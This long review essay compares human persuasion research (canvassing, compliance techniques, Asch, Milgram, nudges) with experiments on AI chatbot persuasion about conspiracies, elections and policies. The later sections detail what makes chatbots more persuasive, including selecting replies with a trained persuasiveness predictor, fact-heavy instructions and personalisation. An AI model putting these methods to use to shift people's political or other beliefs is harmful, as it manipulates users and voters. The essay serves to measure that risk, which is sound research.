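*Science* retracted an earlier paper that had reported lasting effects from the same Los Angeles organisation's canvassing on same-sex marriage, so later experiments matter more than usual. In Kalla and Broockman (2020), *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in three field experiments. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no effect. The same conversations with an exchange of personal stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. If answers had a standard deviation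 of 25 to 30 points, that is about two points out of 100. The other two experiments supported the finding. The effect is durable, but the 10 points from Miami look like the top of the range.

According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, Broockman and Kalla found that these conversations also had lasting effects by phone, though somewhat smaller ones, and that the canvasser's own story mattered most. Listening seems to matter less than people assume. In *Listen for a change* (2025), a personal story was just as persuasive without good listening, though participants thought better of a persuader who listened well.

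The method doesn't work on every issue. The Assembly reports that it had no effect in Broockman and Kalla's one experiment on abortion. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) found that such conversations could build support for policies on racial equity, but concluded that the method is "not a panacea".

### Techniques for getting a yes

Books on influence teach sequences of requests that are supposed to make people more likely to comply. Psychologists have tested three of them extensively.

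The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a request so small that nearly everyone agrees, such as signing a petition, and follows it with a larger one. It may work because people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful. Meta-analyses put the average effect at a correlation of 0.15 to 0.17, which is a difference in compliance of roughly 16 percentage points when about half of the people asked comply overall. But in one meta-analysis, nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

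The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that nearly everyone refuses. In the classic version, the experimenter asks students to spend two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders, and when they decline, asks them to take some of the young people to the zoo for an afternoon. The second request sounds like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021. Of the people who refused the large request, 51% agreed to the smaller one, compared with 34% of those who heard only the smaller one.

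People who agree to go to the zoo may not turn up. When Feeley and colleagues pooled the research on this technique in 2012, they found that it made people more likely to say yes, but its effect on whether they then did what they had agreed to was not statistically significant. This would make sense if the technique works by making a refusal awkward, because the awkwardness ends with the conversation. The technique is still as useful to a persuader who needs only a signature on the spot, but it may lose most of its benefit when the person has to act days later.

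Low-balling means getting someone to agree to good terms and then making the terms worse, as when a car dealer claims to have found an extra charge after the customer has decided to buy. Burger and Caputo found an odds ratio of 2.47 in a 2015 meta-analysis, which means that if 30% of people would have accepted the full terms from the start, about 51% would accept them this way. The technique works reliably only when the person has committed publicly, the same requester comes back, and the change is modest, so it would be a poor way to get someone from a small favour to a crime.

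### Groups and orders

The largest effects come from experiments in which the persuader offers hardly any reasons. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But each participant sat in a group whose other members were working for Asch, and when they all gave the same wrong answer aloud, the participant went along with them about a third of the time. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 and found nearly the same rate. Rod Bond's 2005 meta-analysis of 125 such experiments found an average effect of 0.89 standard deviations.

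Conformity fell to between 5% and 10% when just one other member of the group gave the right answer. It also fell substantially when the other dissenter gave a different wrong answer, so participants only needed to see that it was possible to disagree. Asch measured answers spoken in front of other people, so many participants had probably never believed the group.

Stanley Milgram's experiments, which began a decade later, replaced the group with an authority. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* describes the standard version. Volunteers, mostly men, believed they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock for each mistake he made, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 each time. The other man was an actor, and the shocks were not real. Every volunteer went as far as 300 volts, and 65% went all the way to 450.

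Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment with 740 participants and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. That figure depends on which versions Milgram chose to run, so it doesn't estimate how obedient people are in general. It is more useful to compare the versions, which shows that obedience depended on how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, and on how far away he stood. It also depended on how close the participant was to the victim, physically and personally, and on whether other people urged the participant to stop. When two supposed fellow participants refused to go on, only 10% of participants continued to 450 volts.

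Argument played almost no part in this. The experimenter mostly repeated that the volunteer had to continue, and nobody came away with a new belief about whether it is right to shock people for forgetting words. His influence came from the laboratory, a role that people had agreed to obey, and the fact that refusing meant defying him to his face. The small steps probably helped as well, because someone who has just given a shock of 150 volts has no obvious reason to stop at 165. The evidence for this is weaker because Milgram used the same steps throughout, so Haslam and colleagues could not compare versions with and without them.

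*Manufacturing Pessimism* accepts that Milgram's experiments demonstrate the influence of a situation, but cites archival research suggesting that he kept adjusting his procedure until most people obeyed. If so, the 65% obedience rate is closer to what someone can get by controlling every detail of a setting than to what an ordinary order achieves. As in the snake and acid experiments, some volunteers may also have trusted that a university would not let anyone come to harm.

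The basic effect has nevertheless held up. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) used a shorter version of the experiment that stopped at 150 volts, and 36 of 40 people in the usual role pressed every switch. Grzyb and Dolinski predicted that people who had first taught the other person the material would be less obedient. The results partly supported this, which fits Milgram's finding that people have a harder time hurting someone they have some connection with.

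### Allowing for the failures nobody published

Some of these averages are too high, because journals have tended to publish successes. Research on nudges shows how much this can matter. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as by adding a reminder or changing the default, without removing any options. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled the published experiments and concluded that nudges were effective on average. That year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, allowing for unpublished null results, and found no good evidence that any average effect remained.

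Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos could check for selective publication more directly than with a statistical correction, because two American government units had kept records of all their trials, including the failures. In a 2022 paper, they compared these trials with nudge studies published in academic journals. Nudges changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal studies and 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials, which involved 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

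The studies differ in how many unfavorable results could be missing from them, so dividing every figure by six would be a mistake. Coppock and colleagues reported all 59 of their experiments, so their average needs no such discount. Kalla and Broockman asked other researchers for unpublished work and heard of at least five more experiments with null results, but including these would only have moved their average, already near zero, closer to zero. Asch's effect replicated at full size more than 70 years later. The averages for foot-in-the-door and low-balling most need a discount, because they come from many small published studies. If the foot-in-the-door effect shrank as much as the nudge effects did, it would fall from 16 points to less than three.

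### What the baseline looks like

The table gives each effect in percentage points, or in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kind of influence | Evidence | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact just before a general election | Field experiments pooled by Kalla and Broockman | 0.1 points of the vote | Near or on election day |
| Campaign contact about a ballot measure | Field experiments pooled by Kalla and Broockman | 3.2 points of the vote | Near or on election day |
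| One or two presidential advertisements | 59 experiments, 34,000 people (Coppock and colleagues) | 1.2 points in favourability | At once |
| Doorstep reminder to vote | Field experiment in New Haven (DellaVigna and Gentzkow) | About 9 points in turnout among people reached | Election day |
| Doorstep conversation, Miami | Field experiment, 501 people (Broockman and Kalla) | About 10 points in warmth | Up to 3 months |
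| Doorstep conversation, later experiment on immigrants | Field experiment (Kalla and Broockman) | About 2 points, assuming a typical spread of answers | Up to 4 months |
| Foot-in-the-door | Meta-analyses, not corrected for missing studies | About 16 points where half comply | Mostly soon after the request |
| Door-in-the-face | Genschow and colleagues' replication | 17 points in saying yes | At once |
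| Low-balling | Burger and Caputo's meta-analysis | About 21 points from a start of 30% | Mostly soon after the request |
| Unanimous group | Asch's experiments and the 2023 replication | About a third of answers | At once |
| Orders from an experimenter | Milgram's standard version | 65% obeyed to the end | At once |

Unsolicited messages have small effects, usually zero to three points. Conversations with willing participants have larger effects, roughly two to ten points, and part of the change can last for months. Immediate pressure from a group or an authority can move a third to two thirds of people, but only while they are in a setting someone else controls, and a single dissenter can undo much of the effect.

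The rows show different kinds of influence, so a better persuader would not simply progress from one to the next. Milgram's volunteers did something terrible for an hour without changing their minds about anything. The voters in Miami changed their minds a little, but nobody asked them to act. An AI that became twice as good at conversation would not gain the power that Milgram's experimenter had. For that, it would need a role that people had agreed to obey, and those people would have to find it hard to leave or to ask anyone else.

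A fair test of whether an AI exceeds the human record therefore compares it with people attempting the same thing. Chatbots usually argue with people who have agreed to talk, about policies those people have not thought much about. The closest human figures come from ballot measures and doorstep conversations. Comparing a chatbot's result with the 0.1 points from a general election would greatly exaggerate its advantage, because much of the difference would come from the subject and the willing audience.

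## Measuring what one conversation with an AI does

Since 2024, tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments in which a chatbot tried to change their minds. The average effect immediately after the conversation has ranged from about one point on a 100-point scale to more than 20 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from the topic and the comparison group, as in research on human persuaders, so the same chatbot could appear weak in one experiment and strong in another.

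### How the design pushes the result up or down

Most of these experiments have people rate a claim before and after a randomly assigned conversation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), for example, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and marked their belief in it on a slider. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. Participants sent two to ten messages, as they chose, and then marked the slider again. Because the chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, the researchers followed every conversation that promoted a theory with one that corrected it.

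The choice of comparison group can double the measured effect. If the comparison group talks to a chatbot arguing for the opposite side, instead of chatting about something neutral, the difference between the groups is the sum of two effects, and the average effect of one chatbot is half that difference. Some reports give only the change in people's views from before the conversation to after it. This can exaggerate the effect on people who started out strongly opposed, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever they heard in between.

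People change their views more on subjects they know little about, so the choice of issue affects the result. Recruiting people who are unsure, or having the chatbot argue against whatever each person already thinks, leaves more room for movement and raises the average change. Letting people discuss the issue they care about most may lower it, since they have probably heard the main arguments before.

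Recruitment, payment and dropout can all inflate the measured effect of a conversation. Researchers mostly recruit from online panels and pay people to finish, so participants read arguments they might ignore elsewhere. People who sign up to talk to a chatbot may also be unusually open to one. In an exploratory analysis of Canadian data, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. If people who dislike the conversation quit halfway, those who remain will be easier to persuade than the group that started.

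Whether people suspect a chatbot's motives seems to matter more than whether they know it is an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that a chatbot could reduce conspiracy beliefs even when people thought it was human. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Experiments that present a chatbot as neutral will therefore tend to find larger effects than a political party could get with its own branded chatbot.

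### The conspiracy study that changed expectations

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, talk to 2,190 conspiracy believers about the theory each of them held. Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would be 16 points for someone who started at 80 out of 100. Many researchers had thought that a short conversation could do little to change such beliefs. On a common view, the beliefs meet psychological needs, so evidence against them has little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence was too weak and too general.

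In 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the journal investigates them. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not apply the participant screening rules as the article described, and a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and his co-authors themselves reported these problems to the journal. They say their corrected analysis gives results of similar size, and *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it published the notice.

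The corrected analysis may change the exact figure, but the evidence for the effect does not depend on that dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The study therefore passes the last of the six checks, replication by researchers who had no part in the original work.

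*Just the Facts* (2026) attributes most of the effect to relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence, and notes that Costello and colleagues had told participants the AI was neutral. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested a chatbot on theories about two recent crises, including the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. The chatbot reduced belief in these too, although no large body of evidence against them existed yet.

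### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on a harder subject, the choice between two candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference on a scale with one candidate at 0 and the other at 100, talked to a chatbot that supported one of them, and rated their preference again. The researchers ran the experiment in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. They ran a similar one on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

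Neither the election experiments nor the main test on the ballot measure had a neutral control group. The table therefore gives the gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots, and half that gap as the average effect of one chatbot.

| Vote | People in the analysis | Gap between opposing chatbots (95% confidence interval) | Average effect of one chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | 1.4 points |
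| Canadian federal election | 1,530, including a version without facts | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | 5.0 points |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118, including three altered versions | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | 5.0 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | 193 people without extreme views | 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) | 11.4 points |

News reports often give larger figures because they cover only the people who started out opposed. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points when it discussed policy, and that opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points. Waldron also reports that the chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points, but one of the researchers gave the figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than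 traditional political ads*. Opponents have the most room to move, so these figures overstate the chatbots' effect on voters as a whole.

In the article's published peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that the American effect was small because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. Other results fit this explanation. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. The large effect in Massachusetts shows that Americans are not especially hard to persuade on every topic.

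Part of the difference comes from the design, because half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, which persuaded people less than policy did. The study's regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and 1.9 for those about personal qualities. Even the 3.8-point gap is well under half the size of the Canadian and Polish effects, which also came from conversations about policy.

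Timing is unlikely to explain the differences between the countries. In American field experiments, campaign contact does less as a general election approaches, so if timing were the main cause, the American chatbot experiment should have found the largest effect. It took place about two months before the vote, while the Canadian one took place in the last week and the Polish one in the last two weeks. Nobody has directly tested whether prior knowledge explains the differences, for example by teaching some voters about an unfamiliar candidate before they talk to the chatbot.

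### Seven models and a campaign video

Advertisements are a useful benchmark because campaigns already spend heavily on them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released in 2025. The chatbots discussed whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

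In the first experiment, a conversation in favour of the lower fees raised the share of people who supported them by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. A 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the same policy raised it by 13.5 points. The comparison is sound in that both groups came from the same pool of participants and answered the same question straight afterwards.

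The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The chatbots raised opposition to the increase by 13.6 points. For the human video, Chen and colleagues instead used the result of a similar video from an earlier study. Its effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' advantage is therefore between about 4 and 8 points, depending on how much one trusts the adjustment.

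These figures look much larger than those from the elections, partly because they measure something different. Chen and colleagues asked for answers on a five-step scale and counted everyone who expressed any support as a supporter. Someone who went from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement would count as a full convert, although that is a move of only 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

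The second experiment used newer models and had each chatbot argue against what the participant already thought. These are the average effects across both issues and both sides:

| Model | Increase in the share agreeing with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 percentage points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 percentage points |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 percentage points |

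Claude also came first and Grok last in the first experiment's overall ranking, so the order is probably not just chance. But the order depends on the instructions. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points, slightly higher than Claude's best result, when the researchers simply told it to persuade, but dropped to 11.0 when they told it to rely on information.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their evidence is mixed. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, whereas the newer models clearly beat the video. However, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the models, even though it had scored roughly twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult exam of expert knowledge. A forecaster therefore can't infer a model's persuasiveness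 from its scores in other subjects.

### Why the average difference from humans was zero

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI directly with human persuaders. Across 12 comparisons, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This means that the models did about as well as the people, not that they persuaded nobody, so it does not necessarily contradict the results above.

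The average also combines very different experiments. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation, and in four of those seven the AI was GPT-3, the oldest model in the analysis. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so the newest model in their data was Claude Sonnet 3.7. The analysis includes none of the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

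The results varied more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the topic, or the format (a conversation or a single message) could account for this. None had a significant effect on its own, but a statistical model combining all three explained 82% of the variation between studies. In that analysis, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation, and better on health than on politics.

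These explanations are tentative because the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results. Hölbling and colleagues warn that with so few data, a statistical model can fit chance variation. The analysis also ranked the GPT-3 models above the GPT-4 ones, which is hard to believe. The meta-analysis is good evidence that AI had no general advantage over people in the experiments up to early 2025, but it provides little evidence about conversations with later models.

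### Whether participants are just being polite

A sceptic could still attribute all these numbers to demand characteristics, the cues that let participants guess what the researchers hope to see. Comparing two chatbots that argue opposite sides does not remove this problem, because each group feels some pressure to agree with its own chatbot, and politeness would widen the gap between the groups.

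Lin and colleagues' experiments partly test whether the pressure to please explains the measured effect. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence. Participants could still tell which candidate the chatbot supported, so the pressure to please should have been similar. The gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

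If politeness had the same effect with and without facts, it accounts for at most the gap that remained without them. On these estimates, that is about two fifths of the original effect in Canada and about a fifth in Poland. The true share is probably lower, since a chatbot without facts may still persuade some people.

The test has a weakness, though, because its instructions banned rationality and critical thinking as well as facts. One of the article's reviewers called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing". People may find it harder to pretend that a weak argument convinced them, in which case the pressure to please was not quite the same with and without the facts. The results for people's stated votes were also less clear. In Poland, removing the facts did not significantly change whom people said they would vote for in the first round.

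In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reported another experiment, with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Some talked to a chatbot that checked their claims, some had an unrelated conversation, and some read a statement that their claim was wrong, which made the desired answer obvious without giving any arguments. The conversations about fraud reduced people's confidence in their claims more than the statement did. Anyone who wanted to please the researchers could have done so after reading the statement, so the arguments must have added something, unless people felt more obliged to agree after a longer exchange.

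Together, these results make it unlikely that politeness explains most of the effect, but it could still account for a few points. The doorstep experiment in Miami guarded against politeness better, because it measured attitudes in a survey that seemed unrelated to the canvasser. Researchers could do the same with chatbots by having one organisation run the conversation and another send the survey a few days later.

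### Setting the results beside the human baseline

The table compares the chatbots' immediate effects with the closest human figures. "Points" are on a 0 to 100 scale, except in entries about a share or a vote.

| Subject | One conversation with an AI | Human persuasion | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 1.4 points in preference between the candidates (Lin and colleagues) | 1.2 points in a candidate's favourability, from one or two advertisements (Coppock and colleagues) | Different questions, and more time with the AI |
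| Ballot measures | 11.4 points in support (Lin and colleagues) | 3.2 points of the vote, from campaign contact (Kalla and Broockman) | The AI figure is immediate and leaves out people with extreme views |
| College fees for immigrants | 20.3 percentage points in the share who support it (Chen and colleagues) | 13.5 percentage points, from a short video | More time with the AI |
| Minimum wage | 13.6 percentage points in the share opposed to the increase (Chen and colleagues) | 5.9 percentage points, from a short video | More time with the AI, and the video comes from an earlier study |

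In the American presidential election, the chatbots did about as well as ordinary advertisements. Waldron reports that they were roughly four times as effective, but this compares the 3.9-point shift among Trump voters who discussed policy with the advertisements' average effect on everyone. The chatbots had a somewhat larger advantage in stated votes, where halving the gaps between the opposing chatbots gives an effect of 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the advertisements. Lin and colleagues told reviewers that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the American election.

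The chatbots' advantage looks bigger on less familiar subjects, but those comparisons are also less even. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words. A video of 30 to 60 seconds contains 75 to 150 words at an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute. The chatbot therefore used about four to eight times as many words, and the person reading them had to keep replying. A human given the same time and attention might have closed some of the gap.

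The back-and-forth of a conversation may not make AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared interactive and personalised AI messages with a generic one and found that neither was clearly more persuasive. This conflicts with the meta-analysis, which found an advantage for conversation. The 2025 result deserves more weight on this point because it compares the formats within the same experiments, whereas the meta-analysis compared them across studies that differed in many other ways. But the experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer models may make better use of what people tell them.

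Whether a comparison is fair depends on its purpose. A campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement can reasonably compare a long chat with a short video, as long as it counts the people who would watch the video but never open the chat. Someone who wants to know whether AI is the better persuader has to give both sides the same audience, subject and time. The contests between AI and expert debaters come much closer to meeting those conditions.

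## Finding out why AI out-persuades skilled people

AI has out-argued people with far more practice at persuasion than the average volunteer, including world champion debaters. The evidence suggests that this is mostly because a chatbot can write far more than a person in the same time, and fill it with facts or with statements that look like facts. This is a more ordinary explanation than the one someone who expects superpersuasion might give, that the models have found a hidden way round people's judgement.

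### The contests with skilled people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which human and AI persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Three experiments measured agreement with British policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so an "AI" label can't explain the results, though some participants may have guessed which they were talking to.

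To find strong human opponents for the AI, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of an online panel and invited the best. They also recruited competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals that everyone would argue about, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

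| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best of the tournament (87) | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |

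The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary people, so skill matters. A group average could still hide an exceptional persuader, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, about four points below the AI's. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which would make a true outlier look less unusual. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

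In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had collected more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and the AI by 21.3. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. All of these contests were in text, and the canvassers might have done better by voice or face to face.

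### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The debaters had a good chance to learn any trick of the AI's that people could copy. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Their gap with the AI, measured within the same experiment each time, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. Eight hours is not long, but these were successful competitive debaters who had been shown what works.

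Shortening and slowing the AI's replies did eliminate its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. People did not give up on the slower AI, since their conversations with it had about as many turns as before.

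The slowed AI used the same models, which still had whatever they had learned about human psychology. If their advantage came from a technique that works in a few words, as the hidden commands of neuro-linguistic programming are supposed to, they should have kept some of it. But at human speed and length, they were about as persuasive as the best people in the experiment.

People's ratings of the conversation fit this. When the AI was slow and brief, they rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell about half as much. They also found the AI more human.

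### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI out-persuaded people because it made so many claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Once they allowed for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI no longer made a significant difference.

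The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, so sounding more certain does not explain its advantage. Most of the human conversations relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening instead of facts, and these were no more persuasive than the rest. The number of claims also predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of words did.

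But 13 averages that fall close to a line don't prove that claims caused the persuasion, and one comparison within the same experiment doesn't fit. The coaching figures imply that the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12, at similar speed and with messages of similar length, yet the two were equally persuasive. Going from 12 claims to 37 had come with a gain of 4.2 points. If only claims mattered, going from 4.6 to 12 should have been worth nearly as much:

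4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points

The confidence interval for the real difference has an upper limit of 1.6. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, but it suggests either that the debaters persuaded people more with each claim or that the number of claims is partly a proxy for something else, such as the length of a reply.

Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. The last would be closer to manipulation than the first, because the reasons themselves would have little effect. A better experiment would fix the length and speed of the messages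 and randomly vary how many claims they contain.

### Model size, training and instructions

In earlier experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, they had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political positions. A typical conversation moved people by about 9 points. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added.

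| Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, in open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method in leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 points (not significant) |
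| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This method made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, so persuasive AI doesn't require the resources of a leading laboratory.

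The effect of size is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers found a clear effect among open models they had trained in the same way, but no reliable trend among commercial models, whose developers train them differently. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, despite probably being much larger.

The researchers also compared eight strategies by changing the model's instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, or arguing from the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, the kind of conversation that worked on doorsteps in Miami, also did worse. It may work less well for a chatbot than for a canvasser because a chatbot has no life story to exchange.

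As in the contests with debaters, strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. The number of claims explained only 44% of the variation in effect across all the conditions in the study, and 75% among commercial models, so the 89% from the later experiments looks like the high end of what the number of claims can explain.

Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did in these experiments, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but this study was far larger. The advantage may not come from the back-and-forth itself, because the written message was only 200 words long and a conversation lets the model say much more.

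The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. That is a large effect for about ten minutes of text, but it comes from using all the known methods together and falls far short of persuading almost anyone of almost anything.

Other experiments give conflicting results on which kind of training helps. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on persuasive arguments and had 835 Americans read texts from several versions of it. Training the model to imitate good arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, but then training it to prefer the better of two arguments added nothing. The first result may overstate the benefit, because the comparison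 was with a version trained only on conspiracy websites. In the same experiment, texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than a neutral text.

Newer models may be making more claims without anyone asking them to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot with the same persuasion instructions made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the study of 19 models. The most likely reason is that the model was newer, though nobody has compared the two models directly. If claims do cause persuasion, models could become more persuasive just because developers are training them to be more informative.

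### Personal data and psychological profiles

Fears about personalised persuasion owe much to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy famous for supposedly swaying voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election with advertising tailored to their personalities. The side it was said to have helped won both times, but an election has no control group. Crediting the personality profiles would require evidence that matched messages moved voters further than the same messages sent at random. Without that comparison, Cambridge Analytica's reputation is no better as evidence than Vicary's claims about popcorn sales.

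In controlled experiments, personal information about the people they were talking to made chatbots slightly more persuasive. In the study of 19 models, the researchers gave some chatbots the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In more elaborate versions, they also used details such as age, gender and party to train the model or choose its replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method gained more than one point in any of the experiments. The sample was large enough to detect this small effect, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large one.

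The GPT-4 experiment that reported 81.2% higher odds of agreement doesn't contradict this, because it can't show how much personal data helped. The figure compares an AI that had the data with human opponents who didn't, so it combines any benefit of the data with any advantage of being an AI. Measuring the benefit of the data alone requires comparing the same model with and without it.

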